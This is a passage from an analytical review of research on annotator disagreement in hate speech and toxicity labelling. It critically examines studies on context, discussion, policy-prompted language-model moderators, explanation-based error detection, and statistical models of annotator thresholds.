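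Context helps programs too. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022) studied replies to Argentine newspapers on Twitter. When their programs also received the newspaper's post, macro-F1 rose by 4.2 points for detecting hate and 5.5 points for identifying which characteristic a reply attacked. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts each label equally.

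For *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), three of the researchers relabelled 76 disputed tweets from HateXplain, a dataset with the labels "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". They used the United Nations definition of hate speech, context from other tweets by the same person, and discussion. They judged 37 of the original labels (48.7%) to be wrong.

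"Wrong" is a strong word for these labels because people chose them before anyone gave them this definition. The researchers also agreed only moderately before they talked, with an alpha of 0.52, compared with 0.68 and 0.71 when they relabelled tweets for stance and sentiment. They then looked up more information about the Twitter users and discussed each disputed tweet until they agreed. Because they had to reach a consensus, the study could not show whether any of these disagreements were impossible to resolve.

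### Letting annotators argue

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, did allow for that result. They compared a task that researchers consider subjective with one that has official answers, though neither involved hate speech. Crowdworkers judged either whether an Amazon review was sarcastic or whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The researchers put them in groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of written discussion, each member privately chose a label or the option "irresolvable". A disagreement counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label.

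The sarcasm task produced more initial disagreement, but the groups were not significantly worse at resolving it. They were less likely to reach agreement when members attributed the dispute to personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. In the statistical model, the odds of resolution were about a ninth as high when all members of a group blamed personal taste as when none did.

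This seems to support the idea that subjective disagreements survive discussion. But members gave these reasons after the discussion, so a group may have decided the question was a matter of taste because it had failed to agree. The comparison between the tasks is also uncertain, because the model treats fuzzy definitions as a separate factor. Workers blamed fuzzy definitions more often for disagreements about sarcasm (43%) than about places (28%), so adjusting for them could hide a real difference between the tasks.

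Discussion made people more accurate on the sentences with official answers, but just learning that others disagreed did not. However, groups in which one person wrote much more than another were more likely to agree than groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount, so some people may have given in without being persuaded.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, came closer to hate speech by studying toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Their annotators marked a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single rating. Unsure annotators mark wide ranges, so the average width measures ambiguity. Annotators who are confident but hold different views mark narrow ranges that are far apart, so Chen and Zhang measured disagreement by how much less the ranges overlapped than they would by chance.

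New annotators then rated the same 50 comments with either the preceding comment or extra guidelines that other crowdworkers had written after discussing their own disagreements. Seeing the preceding comment reduced ambiguity by 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of the comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth, about half the 22.2% reduction in a parallel experiment on word similarity. Chen and Zhang suspect that disagreements about toxicity are harder to resolve.

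A tenth of the comments is only five, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme when measured again. Two results partly check for this effect. Context did not significantly reduce disagreement about the most disputed comments, and the guidelines did not significantly reduce the ambiguity of the most ambiguous ones. Each change therefore seems to have helped mainly with the problem it was meant to solve.

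The guidelines made no significant difference to disagreement across all 50 comments. Context raised disagreement by 3.54%, but the increase did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. They suggest that context may settle what a comment means but expose different ideas of what counts as toxic. The guidelines also left much to judgement. One listed condescending remarks as likely to be toxic, which helps only if people agree on what is condescending.

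Live discussion is expensive, so *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) proposes using a language model as the discussion partner. This would make it much easier to test many disagreements about hate speech. But if one model talked to every annotator, it might push them all in the same direction, and their agreement would then reflect the model's influence more than the content of the posts.

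### Programs that read the policy

Until recently, a company that changed its policy needed new labels to train its programs. Now it can instead give a language model the policy along with each post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines moderation as estimating the probability that content violates a given policy. Under this definition, the program doesn't have to determine whether a post is hateful in general. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a program that retrieves the relevant parts of a detailed hate speech policy, including explanations and borderline examples, and classifies whether the post falls under it.

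A moderation system that follows a written policy can only judge as clearly as the policy is written. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how these systems treat reclaimed slurs, gives the example of ShieldGemma, whose policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to protected groups. An affectionate use of a reclaimed slur fits both descriptions. Another system, WildGuard, has a category for toxic language and hate speech but doesn't define it.

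In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), a program uses labelled examples to learn a "playbook" of more detailed rules for interpreting the policy. With Gemini 4 Argon, a recent Google model, this method reached a macro-F1 of 68.35% on HateXplain. It's hard to tell from this score how well the program followed the policy, because HateXplain's annotators had relied mainly on their own judgement. A program that applied the policy perfectly could still disagree with many of their labels, and a playbook learned from those labels may bring back the personal judgements that the policy was supposed to replace.

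Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested whether models change their decisions when the policy changes. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, first decided whether to remove each of 500 tweets without any policy. They then received either a permissive policy, which called for removing only explicit dehumanisation, or a restrictive one, which covered slurs and all derogatory or offensive content. Under the permissive policy, Llama reversed 50.9% of its removals and Mistral 73.4%. Under the restrictive policy, Llama reversed 48.0% of its decisions to allow a tweet and Mistral 58.1%. Barreto and colleagues count every unchanged decision as resistance to the policy.

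This exaggerates the resistance, since neither policy requires every decision to change. After further training on the restrictive policy, Llama removed only 21.3% of the 127 tweets it had originally allowed. But the published results for each type of tweet imply that 99 of the 127 had been labelled neither hateful nor offensive, so the policy gave no obvious reason to remove them. Llama removed 22 of the other 28. Without the extra training, it had removed 61 of the 127, and at least 33 of the tweets it removed must have been among those 99. The training may well have made Llama better at applying the policy.

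*Case as Judge* (2026) points out that small changes in a policy's wording or presentation can change a model's decision about the same content. It proposes comparing each new post with stored cases that already have labels, much as a court follows precedent. Staff would change the policy by relabelling the cases, but they would first have to agree on the labels.

### Obedience or truth?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object that instructions get annotators to comply without making their labels correct. Röttger and colleagues asked the prescriptive group to set their feelings aside, so their agreement shows that they could apply a rule but doesn't show that they had come to share a view. Another team with a different list of protected groups might also reach a kappa of 0.78 but give "I hate boomers" the opposite gold label.

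Röttger and colleagues hold that there is "no single objective truth" about what is hateful, but they argue that in prescriptive labelling the annotator's task is to follow the policy. If the policy does not list age as a protected characteristic, an annotator who marks "I hate boomers" as a violation has made an error, even if they sincerely believe that it is hateful. Disagreement between annotators then means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need improving.

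That is a reasonable account of what a social media company needs, but it doesn't address the question that divides researchers, because people who call hate speech subjective can accept that Twitter's rules have correct applications. It also works better for some rules than for others. An annotator can look up whether a policy protects age groups, but not whether a remark "demeans" someone, and annotators who interpret that word differently may be having the same disagreement as before.

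Much of the subjective judgment seems to shift to whoever writes the policy. Two people who disagree about whether mocking a dominant group can be hate speech will answer the second of Khurana and colleagues' questions differently, and careful drafting can't settle who is right. Their culture's norms can't settle it either if their society is divided over the question.

Moving the decision from annotators to the people who write the policy can still be an improvement. When three randomly chosen annotators vote on a post, nobody can tell which idea of hate speech decided the result. People can read and challenge a written policy, which Röttger and colleagues consider one of the main advantages of prescriptive labelling. They also warn that choosing one belief about hate speech can mean disregarding those of minorities, particularly if marginalised people have no part in the choice.

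Some disagreement disappears without anyone changing their views on hate speech. For example, people may relabel "Found the short guy!" once they learn what it was replying to. The guidelines experiment does not show how much of the fall from 27.5% to 6.3% came from clarification like this, and how much came from annotators applying a rule they thought was wrong. Researchers could find out by having annotators apply the guidelines and then asking whether they personally agreed with each label. If most did, the guidelines mainly helped them work out what they already thought. If many objected, and consistently to the same posts, the disagreement remained but no longer showed in the labels.

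## Can annotators' reasons separate a mistake from a defensible label?

Researchers can also ask annotators why they chose a label. The answers should help to identify errors, which Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) describe in *Position* as labels assigned for invalid reasons. They concede that telling errors from legitimate variation is still hard in practice.

### Explaining a label, then judging it

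In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) devised a two-round method and tried it on natural language inference. Their four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. In the first round, they labelled 500 sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed on. They could choose more than one label and explained each choice in a sentence.

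At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without the writers' names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still approves of their own explanation.

One pair begins with a statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. The annotators had to decide whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5.

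| Annotator | Label | Explanation, shortened | Who approved it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | the text gives only a low price | all four |
| 2 | contradicts | the text says 5 or 6 cents | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | neither | the text gives no maximum price | all four |
| 4 | follows | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | nobody |

In the first round, annotators used all three labels for this pair. In the second, annotators 2 and 4 rejected their own explanations, which left only "neither". "Contradicts" counts as an error even though two other people accepted the explanation for it, because the annotator who wrote an explanation decides whether it is valid.

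Annotators remained divided over another pair, in which students of human misery "can savor" its sadness and the question is whether they will be delighted to see how sad it is. In the end, annotators 1 and 2 approved only the explanation that savouring implies delight, while 3 and 4 approved only those that left the question open. Annotator 1 had originally chosen "neither", the label for leaving it open. Annotator 1's change of mind does not make that label an error, because annotator 3 had also chosen it and stood by it.

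The annotators used 878 labels, counting each label once per pair, and withdrew 129 (15%). They withdrew 25% of the "contradicts" labels and 20% of the "follows" labels, but only 6% of the "neither" labels. The average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, and agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Mistakes therefore explained some of the disagreement, but much of it remained after the annotators had a chance to reconsider.

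The paper also reports that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. The 129 erroneous labels can affect at most 129 pairs, so the higher figure probably includes pairs like the one about misery, where one annotator dropped an explanation but another kept the label.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from annotators' general labeling habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that the four annotators used the three labels in different proportions, which could mean, for instance, that some needed more convincing before they said anything "follows".

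The second round can also show whether people accept reasons for labels they would not choose themselves. Such acceptance would be the strongest sign of genuine subjectivity. The pair about misery does not show it, because each side rejected the other's explanations.

### Can a program find the errors?

The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours for only 500 pairs. To see whether a program could do the work, Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least suspect. They counted how many of the top 100 the annotators had withdrawn.

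| Basis for suspecting a label | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| A classifier trained on the labels finds it improbable | 24 |
| Few of 100 crowdworkers chose it | 35 |
| Few of the four annotators chose it | 42 |
| GPT-4 finds the explanations weak | 46 |
| The other annotators rejected the explanations | 47 |

With every method, more than half of the top 100 were labels that at least one author still defended. For GPT-4 and the measures based on human judgements, almost all of these false alarms came from sentence pairs with several valid labels. If the same happened with hate speech, a program that cleaned a dataset this way would delete legitimate minority views along with the mistakes.

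In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had language models write the explanations as well as judge them. They asked four models to give every distinct explanation they could for each label, but allowed them to skip any label they could not reasonably justify. Three models explained an average of 3.00 labels per sentence pair, the maximum, and the fourth averaged 2.87, while human annotators averaged only 1.76. The models could evidently produce an explanation for almost any label, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a label is right.

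The models then scored their own explanations, and a label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold. The best combination of model and instructions found 31 errors in its top 100, and the others found between 12 and 26. GPT-4 did better with explanations that people had written. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these and may do better.

Zuo and colleagues nevertheless report that removing the errors flagged by language models improves training data more than removing the errors annotators admitted to. They trained small classifiers on the cleaned labels and compared their predictions on other sentence pairs with the answers of 100 crowdworkers. One classifier scored 0.584 without cleaning, 0.550 after the admitted errors were removed, and between 0.586 and 0.642 after the model-flagged errors were removed.

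But crowdworkers make mistakes too, so a classifier can score higher by reproducing common mistakes. The researchers had also chosen the models' thresholds partly to match the same crowdworkers' answers to the original 500 pairs. On a second measure, the predicted label distributions matched the crowd's less closely with cleaning than without it in 23 of 24 comparisons. The experiment does not show that the models are better than the annotators at recognising annotators' mistakes.

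### Inferring the reasons for labels of abuse

Nobody appears to have published a study of hate speech or sexism in which annotators explain their labels and later judge those explanations, as in VariErr. Researchers have mostly inferred the annotators' likely reasons from the disputed posts.

In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) studied 2,574 of the tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues had collected. For each tweet, five crowdworkers had split three to two or four to one over whether it was offensive. A trained linguist assigned each tweet to one of four causes of disagreement.

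| Cause | Typical signs in the tweet | Split 3 to 2 | Split 4 to 1 | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | swearing, threats, words such as "fascist" or "clown" | 996 | 703 | 66.0% |
| Ambiguity | sarcasm, metaphor, rhetorical questions | 302 | 201 | 19.5% |
| Missing information | unexplained pronouns, links, fragments | 218 | 142 | 14.0% |
| Sloppy annotation | a label that is plainly wrong | 2 | 10 | 0.5% |

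On these figures, two thirds of the disagreement is subjective and almost none is error. But the linguist never asked the crowdworkers anything, and followed guidelines that consist mostly of questions about the text, such as whether it contains swearwords. One tweet calls another user "a bumbling fool", and four of the five crowdworkers considered it offensive. The fifth may have thought the insult too mild to count, or may have clicked the wrong button. The linguist put the tweet under subjectivity, but its wording could not have shown whether the fifth crowdworker made a mistake.

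Under the guidelines, a label counts as sloppy annotation only if it marks a clearly offensive tweet as harmless or a clearly harmless one as offensive, so slips on debatable tweets don't count. Sandri and colleagues attribute the low error rate of 0.5% to strict quality control when the dataset was built. That probably helped, but the rate still seems too low. If each crowdworker slipped on 3% of tweets, about 13% of the tweets on which all five would otherwise have agreed would show a four-to-one split. Since 42% of the tweets in the full dataset had unanimous labels, slips would account for more than a tenth of the four-to-one splits.

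The boundaries between the other causes are also uncertain. About 40% of the tweets fitted more than one category, and the table counts only the first. Subjectivity was the category most often accompanied by a second, usually missing information. A second linguist classified 200 of the tweets, and the two linguists reached a kappa of 0.591. If that figure refers to the four main categories and the linguists used each category at similar rates, they disagreed about the cause of roughly one tweet in five. Their kappa is still higher than the 0.26 that the two specialists reached for offensive tweets in the repeated labelling experiment.

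Two NLP researchers also judged labels from the outside for *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025). They reviewed 597 HateXplain posts on which a classifier had contradicted the gold label, and considered 335 of the cases (56%) problematic. Errors were especially likely in these posts, so the figure isn't comparable with Sandri and colleagues' 0.5%. The reviewers also objected to "hate speech" labels on posts without a clear target, so some of these "errors", like those in Xiao and colleagues' relabelling of HateXplain, may be differences of definition.

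### Highlighted words and implied claims

HateXplain contains a limited record of reasons, because annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used these highlights to study posts that some annotators had called hate speech and others merely offensive. It measured the overlap between two annotators by dividing the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. For pairs who chose different labels, the overlap averaged 0.586, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

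Muhumuza and colleagues argue that these annotators were paying attention and had different thresholds for hate. The overlap in the words they highlighted makes it unlikely that many were clicking at random. But someone who highlights the right words and then selects the wrong label by accident also produces a perfect overlap. Annotators who share a misunderstanding of a slur would highlight it too.

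Annotators who chose the same label had an average overlap of 0.568 in the words they highlighted, which is not significantly different from the overlap between annotators who chose different labels. So the highlights show which words annotators reacted to, but not why one person called a post hateful and another called it offensive. A written explanation might have shown, for example, that one of them reserves "hate speech" for threats.

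The closest study to VariErr is probably *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), in which native speakers of six languages read just under 3,000 Reddit comments in their original threads. For a comment that might be toxic, annotators recorded what it implied and about whom, for example that a group has some bad quality. They also recorded the attitudes of the comment's author, the public and experts towards that claim. Two annotators who both call a comment toxic may have understood it differently, which a yes-or-no label would hide.

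Schouten and colleagues examined apparent disagreements between annotators and concluded that they often reflect defensible alternative interpretations rather than noise. This is good evidence against treating every difference as an error. However, when annotators interpret a comment's implications differently, this shows that the comment is ambiguous, not that labeling it is subjective in the stronger sense.

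### Confidence and eye movements

Annotators may not know why they chose a label, or may not want to say, so some researchers look for signs that don't depend on a written explanation. *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 43 German university students who read 90 sentences, mostly about women, while a camera tracked their eyes. After each sentence, the students rated how hateful it was and how confident they were in that rating.

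The researchers reasoned that someone who confidently departs from the average rating has a different opinion, while someone who departs from it without confidence may just be unsure. They divided the ratings accordingly:

| | Close to the others' average | Far from the others' average |
|---|---|---|
| **More confident** | 1,137 (collective opinion) | 881 (subjective opinion) |
| **Less confident** | 775 (collective uncertainty) | 570 (subjective uncertainty) |

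The less confident ratings counted as far from the average 42% of the time, compared with 44% for the more confident ones. If uncertainty were the main source of disagreement, the less confident ratings should have been far from the average more often. The result therefore favours differences of opinion, but only weakly. Unsure people may choose the middle of the scale, which keeps them close to the average, while confident people may choose the extremes. Two students who rate a sentence "hateful" and "extremely hateful" also count as differing, although they would give it the same yes-or-no label.

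The sizes of the four groups are weak evidence of how common subjectivity is. Alaçam and colleagues adjusted the scores to each student's own average, so even a student who was sure about almost everything has some "less confident" ratings. Someone who has misunderstood a sentence may still be very sure of their answer, so confidence is not evidence of correctness.

Students' eyes stopped more often on sentences they later rated as hateful. When students were less confident, their eyes also stopped more often and returned more often to earlier words. But no eye movement during reading predicted how far a student's rating would be from everybody else's, which is unsurprising because readers do not know what others will answer. Gaze may therefore help to detect hesitation, but this study used the ratings to separate opinion from uncertainty.

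In *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes*, Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent (2026) describe bodily signals as less ambiguous than conscious interpretations. They recorded eye movements, heart rate or brain activity from 16 people who viewed 3,984 memes. On average, viewers spent 13.7 seconds on memes that most annotators had labelled not sexist, 15.8 seconds on directly sexist ones, and 17.6 seconds on those that portrayed or criticised sexism.

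The longest times were for memes that may have been criticising sexism, so these times probably reflect the effort of working out the meaning more than a reaction to prejudice. Arcos and colleagues also combined the viewers' signals and matched them to the majority label, which can help a program predict that label but cannot show whether someone who disagreed with it had made a mistake. The brain signals may not be very robust. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026), which analysed recordings from a later edition of the same shared task, found no individual channel that differed significantly after correction for the number of tests.

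### Bad reasons that survive scrutiny

Written explanations remain the most informative of these sources, but they may not show why an annotator chose a label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* describes VariErr's explanations as capturing annotators' reasoning when they labelled rather than later rationalisation, but people can rationalise within seconds. Someone who picks a label carelessly and then has to justify it will usually find something to write, as the language models did, and may approve of it a month later because it still sounds sensible.

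Annotators can also withdraw a good label. In the second round they see everyone's explanations together, and someone who holds a view alone may defer to the others. Weber-Genzel and colleagues hid the writers' names to reduce this pressure, but an annotator who sees four similar explanations and one different one can still tell which view is in the minority. An annotator might also reject an explanation for its poor wording while still believing the label is right.

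Annotators' approval of their own explanations doesn't rule out a shared misreading either. One VariErr item says that as "he" stepped across the threshold, Tommy brought a picture down "on his head". Three annotators wrote that the picture had hit Tommy, and all three later approved their own explanations. The more natural reading is that Tommy hit the person coming through the door. The fourth annotator rejected all three explanations, but the label still counts as valid because the annotators who chose it approved it.

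With hate speech, a reason can be sincere and coherent but rest on prejudice. Suppose an annotator labels "women need to be protected" as not sexist and explains that women are weak and need men to make decisions for them. They would probably give the same reason a month later, and annotators with similar beliefs would approve. "Not sexist" would then count as a valid label under VariErr's rule. Cercas Curry and colleagues object to this, warning that treating every annotator's view as valid gives equal standing to all positions on sexism and racism.

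A project could reject some annotators' reasons, but it would need a standard for deciding which ones are acceptable. The decision is easy when an annotator misstates the project's policy or mistakes a quotation for the writer's own opinion. But if an annotator says a remark about women was "meant kindly", the team has to decide whether kindness is an excuse, which may be what the annotators disagreed about. It is therefore easier to use reasons to find mistakes than to prove that a label is defensible.

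Annotators may also hide their real reasons. An annotator who dislikes Muslims is unlikely to say so and may instead write that a post about them is "only a joke". Researchers could check this by showing the annotator the same joke about another religion some weeks later. If the annotator calls that version hateful, being a joke cannot have been the whole reason. As in the experiment that changed the target of a hateful act, though, the difference would not prove prejudice.

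## Can statistics divide disagreement into its sources?

Annotators' reasons take a long time to collect and may be incomplete or dishonest, so researchers have also tried to infer the sources of disagreement from the pattern of labels. For example, an annotator who often disagrees with everyone else about easy posts is probably careless, and a post that divides careful annotators is probably difficult. It is harder to find a pattern that only defensible differences of opinion would produce.

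### Estimating error rates without the right answers

The best-known method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. They assumed that every item has one true label, which nobody knows, and that each annotator has fixed error rates. For hate speech, these would be how often the annotator misses a hateful post and how often they flag a harmless one.

The calculation usually begins by treating the majority label as true. It estimates each annotator's error rates against those labels, uses the rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be true, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. A label counts for more if it comes from someone who rarely gives it wrongly. Suppose 10% of posts are hateful. Annotator X flags 90% of the hateful posts and 30% of the harmless ones, while annotator Y flags 60% and 2%. A post that X flags has a 25% chance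 of being hateful, compared with 77% for a post that Y flags.

GLAD, a model from 2009, also estimates how difficult each item is. Both methods help to spot careless work, but neither can test whether hate speech is subjective, because both assume that each post has one true label. Suppose six of ten annotators think a generation cannot be a target of hate, the other four think it can, and all ten apply their views without error. Dawid and Skene's method will treat the majority's answer to "I hate boomers" as correct and give the other four a higher error rate, even though that rate would measure only their disagreement with the majority.

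### A model that allows more than one truth

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* borrows a more flexible approach from survey research. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might say two hours in one survey and four in the next, so survey researchers treat each answer as a true value plus an error. In annotation, the true value belongs to the item, not to the person answering. The paper divides the error into parts and then lets the truth itself differ between annotators. This gives five terms:

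| Term | What it covers | Example, for "I hate boomers" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared label | the answer that annotators as a whole tend towards | most people find it harmless |
| Item difficulty | whatever makes the item hard for everybody | nobody can tell if it is a joke |
| Annotator tendency | a habit that one person brings to every item | one annotator flags anything rude |
| Personal reading | one person's stable view of this item | one annotator thinks age groups deserve protection |
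| Momentary noise | whatever changes from one occasion to the next | one annotator is tired and misclicks |

The terms combine into a hidden score, which a formula turns into the probability of each label. Without the personal reading, the model assumes one right answer and treats other labels as errors. Hate speech is subjective only if the personal reading has a large effect and more than one such reading is defensible.

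Statistics can separate an annotator's personal reading of an item from momentary noise only if the annotator labels that item more than once. With a single label, both appear as an unexpected label from one person. The gap calculated earlier between self-agreement and mutual agreement combines personal readings with annotators' general tendencies.

### Testing for one truth or several

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* also proposes a diagnostic for deciding whether a task has one truth or several, and applies it to VariErr, the inference dataset whose four annotators later judged all the explanations. The diagnostic models the chance that a judge accepts a labeller's explanation. That chance may depend on how lenient the judge is, how convincing the labeller is, and how hard the item is to explain. A particular labeller and judge may also agree more often than these three factors would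 predict.

The paper argues that if the task has one truth, items should vary far more than anything else, because some items will confuse everybody while annotators are more or less interchangeable. If the task has several truths, annotators and pairs of annotators should vary far more than items, because people with similar outlooks will keep accepting each other's explanations.

The table gives the estimated variances. An average judge accepts an average explanation about 90% of the time, and the last column gives the chance of acceptance when one factor is a standard deviation less favourable. The paper does not calculate shares of the total variance, but they are easy to work out. A logistic model of yes-or-no answers includes a chance element with a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, which brings the total to 5.64.

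| Source | Variance | Share of total | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1.16 | 21% | 76% |
| Items | 0.94 | 17% | 78% |
| Pairs of labeller and judge | 0.23 | 4% | 86% |
| Labellers | 0.02 | under 1% | 89% |
| Everything else | 3.29 | 58% | |

The paper's own criterion does not support its conclusion that individual truths describe the task better than a single one. By that criterion, labellers and pairs should each have varied far more than items, but their combined figure is only 0.25, about a quarter of the figure for items. The results don't fit the profile for a single truth either, because judges varied slightly more than items.

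The conclusion relies heavily on the differences between judges, which measure how readily each judge accepts explanations in general. Two teachers can differ in how generously they mark the same essays and still agree on which is best, so a difference in leniency is not evidence that an item has two right labels.

Another analysis in the paper seems to have the same problem. It counted a label as an error if the annotator later rejected their own explanation. The variance was 1.41 between annotators and almost zero between items, which the paper takes as evidence that disagreement comes mainly from stable differences between people. But here every labeller is also the judge. When the diagnostic separated the two roles, labellers hardly differed and judges differed a lot, so the 1.41 probably also reflects differences in how lenient the judges are. When the paper instead counted any departure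 from the consensus label as an error, the variance was larger between items (0.55) than between annotators (0.09).

That last analysis also includes a variance of 0.05 between "trials", which the paper presents as evidence of momentary noise. But the two trials are two definitions of error applied to the same labels. Nobody labelled anything twice, so the figure can't show how much annotators vary from one occasion to the next.

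The diagnostic also has no term for a personal reading of a particular item. The VariErr item about savouring human misery split the annotators two against two. Only half the judges accepted each explanation, well below the usual rate, so the diagnostic would classify the item as difficult and count it in favour of a single truth. The split would add to the variance between pairs only if the same people took the same sides on many other items. Readings that divide people differently on each item fall mostly into the remaining 58%, along with slips.

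Four annotators are also too few for reliable estimates of how much annotators vary. Even if we knew the leniency of these four judges exactly, a standard 95% confidence interval for the variance among judges in general would run from about 0.4 to 16. In four of the 16 pairs, annotators judged their own explanations, so some of the variance between pairs may only reflect a preference for their own reasons.

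The paper acknowledges that even a large variance between pairs would be evidence for several truths, but not proof. Two annotators might keep agreeing because both pay too much attention to words that the two sentences share, or because they learnt from the same training examples. Experts might also agree with experts and novices with novices, in which case one group may simply know more. In hate speech detection, two annotators could similarly keep agreeing because both flag every post that mentions Muslims.

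### One scale with many thresholds

Differences in leniency are less of a problem if a model expects them. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, built a hate speech dataset around this idea, using a method from educational testing named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. American crowdworkers answered ten questions about each of 50,000 social media comments, ranging from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The model places comments, questions and annotators on one scale:

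log-odds of the more hateful of two neighbouring answers = comment's score − question's difficulty − annotator's threshold − step between the answers

A question is difficult if only very hateful comments get a "yes". The question about disrespect has a difficulty of −2.26, and the one about genocide has a difficulty of 3.11. The researchers call an annotator's threshold "severity", but a high value means the annotator calls fewer comments hateful. For yes-or-no questions, the model has no step term.

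For example, one of the dataset's reference comments, an insult telling an immigrant to learn the language, has a score of 1.18. The question of whether a comment is hate speech has a difficulty of 0.86. An annotator with a threshold of 0 has log-odds of 1.18 − 0.86 = 0.32, which is a 58% chance of answering "yes". The chance falls to 34% for an annotator with a threshold of 1 and rises to 79% for one with a threshold of −1. These annotators will often disagree about the comment even when none of them has made a mistake.

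Most comments were labelled by only four crowdworkers each, so a comment could seem more hateful than it is because it went to people with low thresholds. To correct for this, every crowdworker also labelled six comments from a common reference set, which made it possible to compare the thresholds of annotators who otherwise saw different comments. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that annotators need not agree with each other as long as each is consistent.

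On this account, "hateful" is vague rather than contested, much like "warm". People disagree about whether 18 degrees is warm but agree about which of two days was warmer. Similarly, annotators would disagree about where hate speech begins but agree about which comments are worse. The complete splits over the Brexit tweets fit this account because they all ran in the same direction, as they would if the Muslim immigrants had lower thresholds on a common scale.

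### What the fit of the model shows

If annotators share a scale, their answers should scatter about as much as the model predicts, which can be tested with a fit statistic. A value of 1 means the scatter matches the prediction exactly, and the ten questions scored between 0.85 and 1.19, within the usual limits of 0.7 and 1.3. The reliability of the comments' scores, which indicates how well the scale distinguishes between comments, was 0.94 out of 1.

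These figures describe only the annotators who remained after Kennedy and colleagues excluded 31.6% of the original 11,143, so they are weaker evidence for a common scale than they appear. Many of those excluded were probably careless. Annotators in one cluster identified a target group in only about one of their 26 comments, although at least six comments in every batch mentioned one. But the team also excluded people whose answers scattered much more or much less than the model predicted. Someone with a coherent but unusual idea of hate, who ranks comments in a different order from everyone else, would also have looked erratic. Excluding such people makes a common scale fit better whether or not the whole population shares one.

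According to *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), Rasch models rest on the principle that poor fit is information about the questions, the annotators or the concept. By that principle, researchers should examine the excluded annotators for evidence that the concept is contested. Having them label the same comments again would separate careless annotators from those with a different idea of hate.

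The high reliability is also partly due to the choice of comments. The team deliberately included comments ranging from messages of support to calls for genocide, and almost anyone can tell those extremes apart. Reliability would be lower in a sample of borderline comments, which are the ones people argue about.

### Does everyone use the same scale?

A single threshold per annotator implies that people judge attacks on every group by the same standard. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tested this on the same dataset in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, estimating separate thresholds for comments about Black people and comments about white people. After adjustment for the comments' scores, Black annotators' odds of choosing a more hateful answer were typically 1.42 times as high when the comment was about Black people, compared with 0.97 times for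 white annotators.

The effect is modest, since odds 1.42 times as high would raise a 50% chance to 59%. Most annotators showed no significant shift, but each had labelled only 26 comments, too few to detect any but a large shift. Liberals and conservatives also differed significantly in how their thresholds shifted. A common scale therefore seems a reasonable approximation, but some people's thresholds depend on who the target is.

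*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) found a larger departure from a common scale. Ten annotators each labelled the same 3,000 Italian comments about immigration as racist or not. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389. All ten agreed that 23.8% of the comments were not racist and that 5.2% were.

The ten annotators clearly had different thresholds for calling a comment racist. One applied the label to 379 comments and another to 1,575, so these two must have disagreed about at least 1,196 comments even if they would have ranked all 3,000 identically. But thresholds did not explain all the disagreement. The model, which allowed as many scales as the data required, placed six annotators on one scale and the other four on a second.

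The two scales correlated at 0.60. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the two groups would agree on which of two randomly chosen comments is more racist about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the scales were unrelated. Cucco and colleagues conclude that a single scale is not enough. The groups diverged most on comments that mixed political opinion with implied hostility, where people might well disagree about both what makes a comment racist and how much racism is too much.

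This is some of the best statistical evidence that racism is a contested concept and not merely a vague one. The annotators had similar social backgrounds, so a more varied group might have needed more scales. However, each person labelled the comments only once, with little training, and the model assumes that every label is a genuine judgement. If four annotators had misunderstood the task in the same way, or had all missed implied hostility when they were tired, they could also have ended up on a separate scale.

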